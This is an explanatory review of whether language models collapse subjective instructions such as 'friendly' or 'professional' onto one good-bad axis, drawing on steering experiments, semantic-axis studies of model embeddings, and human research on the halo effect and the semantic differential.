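# Do language models collapse subjective instructions onto a single good-bad axis?

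## What the question asks and how it can be tested

Some instructions to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have a clear test of success, like a limit of 200 words. Subjective instructions, such as "be witty", "sound professional" or "support the value of freedom", ask for a quality that takes judgement to assess. How finely models distinguish between these instructions is an open question. A model might respond to each as a separate request, or much of its response might depend on whether the word names something good or something bad, so that a request for one good quality also brings a little of every other. Psychologists call a similar tendency in people the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences judgements of separate qualities.

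A user who asks a model to "write a friendly reply" expects a warmer tone and probably wouldn't mind if the reply were also more polite, but doesn't expect the facts in it to change. Similarly, Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025), in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, note that a user who asks for an "enthusiastic" article expects high energy but not dishonesty. They call the effect of such a word on a model's output its operational semantics.

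Instructions do have side effects. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, added "Please be friendly in your response" to the instructions of eight models. Another model judged that six of them then replied less professionally to everyday messages. Under a single good-bad axis, the request should have made the replies more professional, because friendliness and professionalism are both good. Side effects are therefore evidence that a model has collapsed its instructions onto one axis only if they follow the pattern such an axis predicts.

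### Words as vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. A vector is a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow from a fixed origin to a point in space. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, which adjust it based on the surrounding words. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, shows why the adjustment matters with the reply "Not too bad actually", where a fixed vector for "bad" would mislead. The vector after each layer is the model's hidden state, which *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) describes as a pattern of activity across thousands of neurons.

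Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, studied two models from Meta's open Llama family, whose hidden states contain 3,072 and 8,192 numbers. To get one vector for a word such as "army", they gave the model four short prompts about the word and averaged the model's activity across them.

Subtracting the vector for "cruel" from the vector for "kind" gives a direction that leads from cruelty to kindness. A single pair of words is noisy, so Kozlowski and Boutyline averaged the differences over ten pairs of antonyms to get a semantic axis. A word's projection onto the axis measures how far along it the word lies, much as latitude measures how far north or south a town is, regardless of anything else about the town. Cosine similarity compares two directions. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are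 opposite.

With many vectors, one can also look for the single direction that best summarises them all, called the first principal component. The second component best summarises what the first leaves over, and so on, and each accounts for a share of the total variance. Kozlowski and Boutyline give a useful floor for the first component's share. If 32 axes were all at right angles, each component would explain 1/32 of the variance, or 3.1%. If the first component explains much more than that, the axes overlap.

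None of this shows that a model uses a direction for anything. To find that out, researchers intervene while the model runs. In steering, they add a multiple of the direction to the hidden state. In ablation, they remove whatever the hidden state holds along the direction and leave the rest. In symbols, with h for the hidden state, d for a direction of length 1 and α for the strength of the push:

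steering: h′ = h + αd

ablation: h′ = h − (h · d)d

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, steered and ablated a positive-negative direction that they had built from a few dozen adjectives in made-up film reviews. As they steered harder towards the negative end, the model's continuation of a glowing review became gradually more negative. When they ablated the direction, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at telling good reviews from bad ones. So models do use something like a good-bad direction when the task is to tell good from bad, but these results don't show whether they also use it for instructions like "witty" and "professional".

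These methods all rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that qualities correspond to straight lines in the model's space. Braun finds ample evidence that this holds approximately for some qualities. Braun considers the strong version, in which all qualities have universal directions independent of one another, almost certainly false for current models.

### Three claims of rising strength

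The idea of a collapse onto one axis bundles together claims that need different evidence:

1. Geometry: inside the model, the vectors of value-laden words share a good-bad component, with "kind" and "honest" towards one end and "cruel" and "dishonest" towards the other.
2. Steering: moving a word or a text along one quality moves it along the others as well.
3. Instructions: when a model follows an instruction for one quality, other qualities of its output change according to whether they are good or bad.

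The claim about geometry could be true on its own, because the vectors might share a component that has little effect on what the model writes. If the component does affect the output, the claim about steering should hold too, since steering along one direction also steers along every direction that overlaps with it. Only directions at right angles would be unaffected. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes this as the ideal case, in which steering towards one concept doesn't interfere with the others.

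Steering results are harder to extend to instructions, because steering forces the model into hidden states that ordinary text may never produce. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared steering methods with plain prompts in two small models from Google's Gemma family and counted eleven kinds of side effect. With all of these counted, no steering method dominated a plain prompt on the trade-off between the intended effect and the damage elsewhere. A change that appears under steering may therefore come from the steering itself, and only experiments with instructions can settle what someone who types "be friendly" will get.

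### A toy model of a single axis

A small calculation makes the single-axis idea exact. It is an illustration, not a description of any real network. Let g be an arrow of length 1, the good-bad axis, and give each word i the vector

vᵢ = aᵢ g + √(1 − aᵢ²) uᵢ

The number aᵢ lies between −1 and 1 and is the word's position on the good-bad axis, positive for good words and negative for bad ones. The arrow uᵢ, also of length 1, is the private part of the word's meaning. It stands at right angles to g and to the private part of every other word. The square root keeps the whole vector at length 1. When one takes the cosine of two different words, everything private drops out, and what remains is

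cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) = aᵢaⱼ

Now take 28 words with the same position a. The first principal component lies close to g, and its share of the variance is a² + (1 − a²)/28. Three values of a give very different worlds:

| Position a of every word | Cosine between any two words | Share of the first component | Share of each other component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 82% | 0.7% |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 23% | 2.8% |
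| 0 | 0 | 3.6% | 3.6% |

At 0.9 the words differ little except in name, so it is fair to call this a collapse. In the middle row, the first component is eight times the size of any other, yet about 80% of each word's squared length is still private to that word. A large first component in an experiment is therefore evidence that the words share something, but it is not enough to show a collapse.

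The shares in the table are for uncentred vectors. Many analyses first subtract the average vector from each one. With 28 equally good words, this removes the shared axis, because every word has the same amount of it. Subtracting the average doesn't remove the axis if the list has as many bad words as good ones.

The predictions follow from the formula for the cosine. Suppose "friendly" and "professional" both have a = 0.9 and "dishonest" has a = −0.9. Steering a text one unit along "friendly" then raises its projection on "professional" by 0.81 and lowers its projection on "dishonest" by 0.81. If the values are 0.45 and −0.45 instead, the rise and fall are each 0.20. In both cases, steering toward one good quality raises other good qualities and lowers bad ones.

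The next step is to put every such effect in a table, with a row for each quality steered and a column for each quality measured. If there is a single good-bad axis, each entry is the row quality's position on the axis times the column quality's position, except on the diagonal, where the two qualities are the same. One list of positions then determines the rest of the table, so one component must dominate it. The hypothesis fails if that component ranks the qualities by anything other than how good they are, however large the component is.

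Finally, aᵢaⱼ equals aⱼaᵢ, so the effect of A on B has the same sign as the effect of B on A. In a real experiment the two effects may differ in size, because a scorer can be more sensitive to one quality than to another, but this difference in sensitivity cannot change the sign of either effect.

Ablation, which removes g from every vector, provides another check. It reduces all the cosines to zero, so the side effects should disappear while each word's vector keeps the component it doesn't share with the others. That component is 44% of the vector's original length at a = 0.9 and 89% at a = 0.45.

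The signs are the same whether the sharing is strong or mild, so distinguishing a collapse from a modest overlap requires comparing the sizes of the side effect and the intended effect. The side effect is 81% as large as the intended effect when the sharing is strong, and 20% as large when it is mild. Applying any of this to instructions also requires assuming that asking for friendliness moves the output along the vector for "friendly" and does little else.

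### Other explanations for the same patterns

There may be more than one shared axis. Human ratings of words reduce largely to three dimensions: evaluation (good-bad), activity (active-passive) and potency (strong-weak). *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) relates these to valence, arousal and dominance, or how pleasant, intense and powerful a word feels. Models appear to have at least two of these dimensions. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) builds on earlier work which found that valence and arousal were the principal axes of a model's emotion vectors.

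A second axis can explain why two good qualities conflict. If "exciting" and "soothing" are both at 0.6 on good-bad, but at 0.7 and −0.7 on active-passive, their cosine is 0.36 − 0.49 = −0.13, so each lowers the other. Adding more axes cannot explain a pair in which A raises B but B lowers A, because a cosine is the same in both directions however many axes are used.

Some qualities tend to occur together, in people's writing as well as in models'. Braun notes that toxic text usually has negative sentiment, so a model that treated the two as unrelated would be wrong. Good qualities can also conflict. People soften hard truths to spare a friend's feelings, and Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, suspected that warm models would do the same. They trained five models to give warmer replies and tested them on questions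 with checkable answers, some of them medical. The chance of a wrong answer rose by about 7.4 percentage points on average. When two of these models were instead trained on cold versions of the same conversations, their accuracy mostly held steady or improved. Instructing models to be warm, without training them, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

The experiment is evidence against a single axis, because on such an axis more warmth should have come with more accuracy. It does not prove that the models had picked up the human habit of softening.

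Wording is a simpler explanation. Cho and colleagues compared friendly and neutral replies from one small model and found that in 62% of pairs, only the friendly reply had an exclamation mark. The figure was 67% among pairs in which the judge rated the friendly reply less professional, and 29% among the rest. This is only a correlation, but an exclamation mark could make a reply seem both friendlier and less professional without any good-bad axis. Wording can also matter earlier, when researchers build a direction from contrasting examples. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that such a direction may pick up other factors present in the same examples. For instance, if the sentences for "kind" are longer than those for "cruel", the kindness direction will partly reflect length.

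Most of these experiments use a language model to score the output, and that judge may have a halo effect of its own. If a text changes in only one respect, the judge may give it higher scores on everything. The table of side effects would then show one dominant component that comes from the judge rather than the model under test. Researchers can guard against this by having the same judge score ordinary, unsteered text, and by comparing its scores with those of other judges and of people.

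### The predictions applied to 67 behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, built the kind of table that the toy model describes. They started with 67 behaviours of an AI assistant, such as initiative, thoroughness and concision, and found directions that reliably steered about 50 of them in each of three small open models. They steered each of these behaviours at five strengths, and a judge model scored every output on all 67, nearly always from 1 to 4. Between a third and a half of the pairs they tested showed a significant side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, so intervening alone does not explain the side effects.

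One component dominates in all three models, explaining about 64% of the variance. Its size is consistent with a single axis, but it runs from elaboration to terseness, not from good to bad. Initiative, worked examples and step-by-step help are at one end, and punchy copy and minimal answers are at the other.

The component also does not seem to come from the judge's scoring habits. When the same judge scored unsteered text on the same 67 behaviours, the first component explained only 8.6% to 10.0% of the variance. The individual scores are less well supported. Only one person, one of the paper's authors, rated samples without seeing the judge's scores, and their ratings agreed with the judge's closely enough to meet the preset standard on just four of fifteen behaviours.

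The results fit the prediction about signs less well. Where two behaviours significantly affected each other, the effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of pairs. In one of the models, steering towards thoroughness made the replies more open about uncertainty, while steering towards openness about uncertainty made them less thorough. The toy model doesn't allow such pairs, even with more axes. Consistent with this, the cosine between two steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, even in its best variant.

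This is strong evidence that overlap between directions poorly predicts how steering will change an assistant's behaviour. It is weaker evidence about the good-bad axis, because Ong and colleagues chose behaviours to cover an assistant's work, from coding to customer support, rather than to match virtues against vices. A direct test of that axis needs words that people firmly rate as good or bad.

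## The good-bad dimension and the halo effect in human judgement

Psychologists have collected such ratings since the 1950s, often with the semantic differential, a technique that Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum set out in *The Measurement of Meaning* (1957). A participant reads a word, such as "river", and rates it on a seven-step scale between two opposite adjectives, such as "happy" and "sad". The participant then does the same for warm-cold, fair-unfair, brave-cowardly and many other pairs. Some of the questions make little literal sense, since no river is fair or unfair, but people answer them anyway, and their answers follow a pattern.

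### Three dimensions of connotation

To find the pattern, researchers work out how strongly each scale correlates with every other across the words. Suppose the words that people place near "kind" are mostly the ones they place near "beautiful" and "warm". One underlying factor can then stand in for all three scales with little loss. Factor analysis, a close relative of principal component analysis, looks for the few factors that best account for all the correlations at once. With three factors, the model is

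rating of word w on scale s = eₛE + pₛP + aₛA + remainder

The capital letters are the word's positions on the three factors. The small letters are the scale's loadings, which measure how strongly the scale reflects each factor. If the factors and remainders are all uncorrelated with one another and every scale has a variance of 1, the correlation between scales s and t is eₛeₜ + pₛpₜ + aₛaₜ. With only the first factor, the correlation is eₛeₜ, the product of the two scales' loadings, just as each cosine in the toy model was the product of two positions.

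As Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) recount in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, ratings of hundreds of items on dozens of scales could be reduced to three dimensions (evaluation, potency and activity) with surprisingly little loss of information. The same three emerged in a wide variety of countries and cultural groups, for words as different as "moon" and "education", so they may be universal. Osgood's group found that evaluation accounted for most of the variance, according to the Wikipedia article *Semantic differential*.

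The technique measures connotation, the feelings and associations that a word carries, rather than its whole meaning. "Surgeon" and "victory" might both be rated good, strong and active, but nobody would confuse the two. A large evaluation factor in human ratings therefore doesn't show that people treat good words as interchangeable.

Critics have also found that a scale's loadings can change with the thing people rate. "Strong" is usually praise for an argument but often a complaint about a smell. Someone who applies Osgood's scales to a new subject may therefore measure something other than approval without noticing. A questionnaire with twenty adjective pairs that express praise or blame and only two about size will also produce a large evaluation factor almost regardless of what people think. And a participant who has no idea whether a river is fair may instead rate whether rivers are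 nice. The share of variance that evaluation explains depends partly on the questionnaire, so a comparison between people and models needs to use the same words and scales for both.

### Ratings of people, and two kinds of halo

Ratings of people similarly tend to follow an overall judgement of good or bad. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described this tendency in 1920 in ratings of military men, and *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, gives some figures. When one judge rated 137 aviation cadets, the ratings for intelligence correlated at 0.51 with those for physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. When eight judges rated the same men, general ability for officer work correlated at 0.67 on average with flying ability, a highly specialised skill. The textbook attributes these correlations to judges rating a man they like high on every favourable quality.

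That explanation also depends on how closely the cadets' real qualities were correlated. Fit cadets may also have tended to be clever and well liked. Psychologists call the real correlation between qualities true halo, and any correlation the rater adds illusory halo, the term William Cooper used in his 1981 review of the subject. Cooper also discussed how raters who have forgotten the details tend to fill them in from their beliefs about which qualities go together.

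A small calculation shows why a raw correlation can't separate the two. Suppose each rating is the person's real quality plus h times the rater's general impression, and the impression has nothing to do with either quality. Let ρ be the real correlation between the qualities, and give the qualities and the impression a variance of 1. The correlation in the ratings is then

r = (ρ + h²) / (1 + h²)

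Thorndike's 0.51 for intelligence and physique fits very different judges:

| Real correlation ρ | Weight h of the general impression | Correlation in the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 1.02 | 0.51 |

The judge in the top row sees the cadets accurately, and the one in the bottom row invents the whole correlation, so we can't tell from r alone how much of the correlation is real and how much the judge added. Random error in the ratings makes this harder still, because it adds to the denominator and lowers r. Ratings can then be less correlated than the real qualities are, and *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* (Lance, Fisicaro and Lapointe, 1990) discusses several studies that found this.

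The ratings also don't closely follow the real correlation between qualities when it changes. Murphy and Reynolds (1988), in *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, showed people sets of videotapes in which this correlation varied widely. Only extreme differences in that correlation produced reliable differences in the ratings. Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993), in *Nature and consequences of halo error*, called for a moratorium on using halo measures as outcomes in applied research because they thought true and illusory halo were so badly confused.

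An outside measure of a quality can show whether a link between ratings is real or comes from the raters. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, a study of selection interviews, describes a case in which people rated photographs of university students. The raters expected better academic performance from students with more attractive faces. Attractiveness did not correlate with the students' actual performance, so the raters had supplied that link themselves. Wit and friendliness, however, have no outside measure comparable to exam results.

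### The warm and the cold lecturer

Another solution is to change only the general impression. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, did this with 118 University of Michigan students, who watched a seven-minute interview with a Belgian psychology instructor who had a fairly pronounced accent. Half saw him play a warm teacher who enjoyed class discussion and set papers that students seemed to like. The other half saw him play a cold teacher who gave weekly multiple-choice quizzes because he didn't trust students to do the reading. The students then rated how much they would like him and how appealing or irritating they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

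Students' liking averaged 5.48 for the warm teacher and 3.18 for the cold one on an eight-point scale. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version of the same man found them irritating. Students who saw the warm version split about evenly on his accent, but the overwhelming majority of those who saw the cold version found it irritating.

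To check whether the teacher had smiled more when he was playing the warm role, Nisbett and Wilson showed the videos without sound to another 34 students, whose ratings of his appearance and mannerisms hardly differed between versions. In the main experiment, the difference in appearance ratings had a t value (its size relative to sampling error) of 4.71. Even with only 34 students, a difference just as large would give a t value of about 2.5, but the silent videos gave less than 1. The silent videos couldn't show whether his accent differed, and Nisbett and Wilson concede that he may have spoken less harshly in the warm role.

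The students didn't notice any of this. Most of those who answered a question about it said that how much they liked the teacher had not affected their other ratings. Students who saw the cold version said the influence ran the other way, and that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. Raters' own explanations of their ratings are therefore poor evidence about the halo effect.

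The students rated how appealing the accent was, but not how strong it was. A student could hear the same accent in both versions and dislike it in only one. So the experiment is good evidence that liking a person makes his features seem more pleasant, but much weaker evidence that it changes what people perceive the features to be.

Nisbett and Wilson describe an earlier experiment by Landy and Sigall in which the halo effect looks more like a plain error. Male students rated an essay higher when they thought an attractive woman had written it, especially when the essay was poor. However, *Perceptions of Academic Malpractice are not Always Biased by Halo Effects* reports that an attractive face had no effect on judgements of academic misconduct, although the faces were no longer on the screen when participants entered their answers.

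### Two ways of being good

People seem to judge one another's traits on more than one good-bad axis. With only one, they would expect a warm person to be intelligent about as confidently as they would expect that person to be sincere, provided that all three words were equally positive. In 1968 Seymour Rosenberg and colleagues asked undergraduates to sort 64 traits into groups that were likely to occur together in the same person. They then used multidimensional scaling to draw a map on which traits lie close together if people often grouped them together. *Universal dimensions of social cognition* (Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, 2007) describes two lines across this map. One ran from socially bad traits to socially good ones, such as warm, sociable and sincere, and the other from intellectually bad traits to intellectually good ones, such as intelligent, skilful and industrious. The two lines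 were nearly at right angles.

Later research mostly uses two dimensions, warmth and competence. Both are ways of being good, but people can distinguish between them even when an overall good-bad direction predicts their judgements well. In one study of 200 trait terms that Fiske and colleagues cite, warmth and competence together accounted for 97% of the variance in how good the traits seemed overall, with a weight of 0.58 for warmth and 0.42 for competence. On that formula, someone with a warmth of 1 and a competence of −1 would score 0.16, and someone with the opposite profile would score −0.16. Their overall scores are close, but the first person is kind and incompetent while the second is cold and capable, so employers would want them for different jobs.

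When people judge individuals, their ratings of warmth and competence often have a modest positive correlation, which Fiske and colleagues attribute to the halo effect. When people judge social groups, the correlation is often negative. Across the 19 nations in their review, people stereotyped the rich as competent but cold and the old as warm but incompetent. A single axis on which warmth and competence are both good can't produce a negative correlation between them.

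Laboratory studies of traits are limited because the experimenter picks the words, but the distinction between warmth and competence also appears when people choose their own. Fiske and colleagues cite research in which people described more than 1,000 events from their own lives and framed three-quarters of them in terms of morality or competence. Two axes may still be too few. *Four Facets of Social Evaluation*, by Koch, Smith and colleagues, splits warmth into friendliness and morality, and competence into ability and assertiveness, and validates a brief measure of the four in studies with 7,972 people.

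In 1946 Solomon Asch gave students lists of traits that were identical except that one included "warm" and the other "cold". An intelligent person came across as wise when the list included "warm" and as sly when it included "cold". This raises a different difficulty for the toy model, which gives each word a fixed position on the good-bad axis. The position of "intelligent" seems to depend on the traits listed with it.

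### Thrifty, stingy, generous, extravagant

Even with two axes, description and approval are hard to separate, because "warm" is a compliment as well as a description. In 1967 Dean Peabody found a way to pull them apart by using behaviour that has both a flattering and an unflattering name:

| | Spends little | Spends freely |
|---|---|---|
| Approving | thrifty | generous |
| Disapproving | stingy | extravagant |

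People asked whether a thrifty person is more likely to be stingy or generous will say generous if they judge by approval, and stingy if they judge by what the person does with money. Most pairs of opposites can't be used to distinguish these two ways of judging because the words, like "kind" and "cruel", differ in both behaviour and approval.

The logic is easy to put into numbers. Let D be the weight that people give to the behaviour and E the weight they give to approval. Each contributes positively to the similarity of two words that share it and negatively if they differ:

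thrifty and stingy: D − E

thrifty and generous: E − D

thrifty and extravagant: −D − E

If judgement had collapsed onto approval, D would be zero, and "thrifty" would mean the same as "generous" and the opposite of "stingy". When D is larger than E, "thrifty" is closer to "stingy" than to "generous". A researcher can also use the four words to measure each influence separately. Subtracting the average rating of the two disapproving words from that of the two approving words cancels out spending, because each pair contains one word for spending little and one for spending freely. Comparing the columns of the table instead of the rows cancels out approval.

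Peabody (1968), in *Group Judgments In The Philippines*, used 14 pairs of scales built on this principle. Filipinos and Chinese residents of the Philippines judged their own group, each other, Americans and Japanese. They tended to disagree about how favourably to regard one another but to agree about what each group was like. The agreement may reflect a shared stereotype rather than accuracy. Even so, people who differed in approval could give the same description, which would be hard to explain if approval determined the rest of the judgement. Peabody went on to question psychologists' emphasis on evaluation, and defended the point against critics, including Rosenberg, in *Evaluative and descriptive aspects in personality perception* (1970).

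Peabody's design works only where the language has both a compliment and an insult for the same behaviour. English has no good compliment that means "stupid" and almost no insult that means "skilful". As Peabody notes in *Personality Dimensions Through Trait Inferences* (1984), the 1967 study left out adjectives for achievement and affiliation. Those are close to competence and warmth, the qualities on which Rosenberg's axes are based. The results therefore can't show that people separate description from approval for these traits, where the two are hardest to separate.

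The 1984 study added the missing words, though only ten undergraduates took part. When Peabody analysed the 120 traits they judged, the three larger dimensions were descriptive. The factors from the study's 55 scales mixed approval with description until Peabody deliberately rotated them, choosing a different set of axes for the same data. A factor that looks like "good versus bad" may therefore depend partly on where the analyst draws the axes.

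Some instructions that people give chatbots resemble Peabody's four words. "Thorough" and "long-winded" both describe a long answer, and "concise" and "curt" both describe a short one, but only one word in each pair is a compliment. Comparing such words could show whether the main component that Ong and colleagues found reflects approval as well as length.

### Why approval gets into description

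One proposed cause of the halo effect is how people form concepts. In the essay *Valence & Beliefs*, Steven Byrnes uses "valence" for a brain signal that marks a thought or plan as good or bad. He argues that the brain also treats this signal as a kind of sense, like sight or smell. People form concepts by grouping similar things, so they group partly by valence. Valence matters little for the concept "bird" but a great deal for "cult" or "contamination".

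This affects how people answer questions that sound factual. Someone who likes religion but dislikes Scientology is likely to say that Scientology isn't really a religion. Someone who dislikes a ballet dancer will be slower to call the dancer talented, even when asked only about skill, because people use "talented" to group things they feel good about.

Byrnes regards some of this as accurate judgement, because good qualities often go together. A company that makes great mufflers probably makes good tyres. This real correlation is called true halo, and a rater who ignored it would lose information. Some apparent halo may also come from misunderstanding the question. In a 2000 study by Melissa Finucane and colleagues, people who rated a technology as risky tended to rate it as less beneficial, especially under time pressure. Byrnes suspects that some of them took "beneficial" to mean "good,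 all things considered". If so, they judged well enough but answered a different question from the one they were asked. A language model that scores replies for "professionalism" could apply the word just as broadly.

The essay argues from examples and a theory of the brain, and Byrnes doesn't try to measure how much of the halo effect each cause explains. But one part of the argument applies to language models whether or not they have feelings. If approval affects which things people call "talented" or "a cult", then their use of those words partly reflects approval, and a model that learns from their writing will learn that pattern too.

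### What to compare a model with

We should therefore expect some good-bad structure in a language model. Human text contains true halo, and also illusory halo, because its writers had it. Companies also train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which could add the raters' halo. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, think human biases probably enter models through both kinds of training. They tested 20 models for 30 biases from research on decision-making, and found each bias in at least some of the models. This makes it plausible that models inherit human biases in general, but doesn't show how strong a good-bad axis to expect.

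Human ratings also have this structure, so models should be tested for whether they show more of it than people do. Suppose people's ratings of words for "kind" and "beautiful" correlate at 0.6. A model whose ratings also correlate at 0.6 has learned how people use the words, but one whose ratings correlate at 0.9 has lost some of the distinction people make between them.

The right human comparison for a model depends on the task. One person's ratings contain random error, which lowers correlations, and personal likes and dislikes, which can raise them. Averaging over many people cancels much of both. Because a model learns from the writing of many people, the average is the fairer standard for what it has learned about words, and a recent survey of 360 words provides such averages. A model that grades essays does the job of a single human marker, so its halo should be compared with the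 halo that remains in individual markers' scores after real differences between the essays are removed.

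## Word meanings in model vectors: the semantic scales experiments

To compare a model with people's average ratings, researchers need a way to calculate a rating from a vector. They developed one for word embeddings, an older kind of program that gives each word a single vector, whatever sentence it appears in. Word2vec, the most widely used, learns by predicting words from their neighbours, so words that appear near similar words get similar vectors. For example, "doctor" and "lawyer" get similar vectors because both often appear near "work" and "job".

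Opposites such as "kind" and "cruel" also appear in much the same sentences, so their vectors are close together, and a word's distance from "kind" is a poor measure of how kind it sounds. Subtracting one vector from the other cancels much of what they share. In *Semantic projection*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018) measured how much this helps. They placed the words of a category on a line between antonyms, such as animals between "small" and "big", and compared the positions with people's ratings. Over 52 combinations of category and quality, the median correlation was 0.47. It fell to 0.18 when they used only the "more" end of each line, such as "big", and to 0 when they used only the "less" end.

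Such lines can separate qualities that overall similarity mixes together. For example, dolphins and alligators are about the same size but differ in intelligence and danger, so the lines for these qualities can order animals differently. Lines for different qualities were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.095. This is only weak evidence against a good-bad axis, because many of the 17 qualities, such as size, speed and wetness, have little to do with good and bad. The method also worked much better for some combinations than for others, with a correlation of 0.94 for the gender of first names and −0.15 for the cost of cities.

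In *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018) averaged the vector differences between pairs of antonyms to get directions for gender, class and race. They asked 398 people in the United States to rate 59 things, from steak to opera, on scales such as feminine to masculine. In an embedding trained on Google News, the words' projections on the gender direction correlated with these ratings at 0.88. Across four embeddings, the correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.60 for class and from 0.17 to 0.70 for race. The projections follow people's associations with a word, even where these depart from history. For example, both the respondents and the embedding placed techno towards the white end of the race scale, although African American artists in Detroit pioneered it.

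Other researchers studied a wider range of qualities. An, Kwak and Ahn (2018), in *SemAxis*, described words on many antonym axes at once to capture meanings that differ between online communities. Joseph and Morgan (2020) compared embeddings with surveys on 17 dimensions of social meaning and found close agreement on average, though much closer for gender than for race. Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman (2022), in *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes*, applied the method to BERT, a language model in which a word's vector depends on the words around it.

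This early work rules out a collapse of the whole vocabulary onto one axis. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans found that the largest principal component of the 300-dimensional Google News embedding held only 3.65% of the variance. That is about eleven times what it would hold if the variance were spread evenly, but reducing the vocabulary to one axis, or to Osgood's three, would still lose most of the information. Words also differ in topic and grammar, so a few dimensions might still be enough for connotation alone.

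### 301 words on 28 scales

Kozlowski tested this on language models in 2025 with Callin Dai and Andrei Boutyline. Their human ratings came from a survey by Boutyline and Ethan Johnston, which repeated a 1958 questionnaire by the psychologist James Jenkins and colleagues. Jenkins's team chose its 20 scales to cover connotation as thoroughly as possible, and its 360 words because earlier ratings of them varied widely. Boutyline and Johnston kept all the scales and words and added scales for social qualities, such as free-unfree and equal-unequal. They surveyed 1,750 people, roughly representative of the United States, and an average of 24 people rated each word on each scale.

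A questionnaire full of praise and blame could produce a large evaluation factor by itself. The breadth of the 1958 scales partly addresses this concern, but some of the added scales do express praise or blame, which could enlarge the factor a little.

Kozlowski and colleagues used 301 of the words and 28 of the scales. They dropped words that the models split into several tokens, and scales that nearly duplicated another, gave unreliable averages or had too few antonyms. Their main tests used three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. They took the vectors from the embedding matrix, the table in which a model looks up each token before its first layer. For each scale they chose ten pairs of antonyms and computed

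axis = (1/10) Σⱼ (pⱼ − nⱼ) / ‖pⱼ − nⱼ‖

where pⱼ and nⱼ are the vectors for the two words in pair j, such as "kind" and "cruel", and ‖ ‖ means the length of a vector. Dividing by the length gives every pair the same influence, however far apart its two words are. A word's score on the scale is the cosine between its vector and the axis.

These scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. Llama and Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters showed similar but somewhat weaker patterns.

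Qualities that go together in people's ratings also go together in the models. The 28 scales form 378 pairs, and each pair has one correlation in the survey and another in the model's scores. In the 12-billion-parameter model, these two sets correlated at 0.82. But words' scores on two axes can correlate even when the axes are at right angles. Latitude and longitude are at right angles, for example, yet Japan's more northerly cities tend to lie further east. Kozlowski and colleagues therefore also measured the cosines between the axes, which correlated with the survey correlations at 0.76.

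Three principal components held between 40% and 55% of the variance in the models' scores. If the scales had been unrelated, three components would have held about 11%. The components resemble the human ones, but not exactly:

| Component | People's ratings | Gemma's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evaluation: "peace" and "graceful" against "fraud" and "thief" | Evaluation, with good-bad as the leading scale |
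| 2 | Close to potency: "sword" and "army" against "lazy" and "soft" | Vibrancy: "spicy", "fiery" and "charming" against "plain", "slow" and "base" |
| 3 | Activity: "tornado" and "puppies" against "chair" and "box" | Roughly activity: "rapid" and "danger" against "calm" and "slow" |

The models and people differ most in the second row. The leading scales for the models' second component are blank-colourful and bland-savoury, and one end of each is more complimentary than the other. So vibrancy may be a second way of being good, much as competence is for people, rather than a neutral quality like size.

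Compared with human ratings of the same words, these embeddings don't seem to exaggerate the good-bad dimension or blur the distinctions between good qualities. The correlations between scales were weaker in the models than in the survey, and the first three components explained less of the variance.

A lack of room doesn't explain the overlap either, because a space with thousands of dimensions can hold a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, while many of the cosines between the semantic axes are between 0.1 and 0.3. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argued in 1986 that overlap of this kind is useful, because it lets a network apply what it learns about one thing to similar things.

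### Pushing "winter" towards beautiful

To test whether this overlap affects what a model does, Kozlowski and colleagues intervened on the vectors. They asked a model whether it associated "winter" more with "kind" or "cruel", and supplied the beginning of the answer so that the next word had to be one of the two. The model's rating was the probability of "kind" divided by the combined probability of both words. They averaged this rating over ten pairs of antonyms, with each pair presented in both orders.

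They then moved the vector for "winter" in the embedding matrix towards the beautiful end of the ugly-to-beautiful axis, by 35% of the vector's length, and rescaled the result to its original length. If "winter" starts at right angles to the axis, the new vector has a cosine of 0.33 with the axis and 0.94 with the old "winter", so it still recognisably represents the same word. When they asked about kindness again, the model rated "winter" as kinder than before.

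They repeated this for all the words and every combination of scales. The size of a side effect was roughly proportional to the cosine between the two axes. In the smallest model, the pairs of scales that overlapped most had average side effects of about 10 percentage points. The effects were smaller in the two larger models, but the relationship with the cosine remained.

Adding beauty to "winter" also moves its vector towards kindness, because the two axes overlap. The model's higher kindness rating for winter could therefore accurately reflect the new vector. This resembles a halo effect, but differs from the experiment with the warm and cold lecturer, where students were judging the same man.

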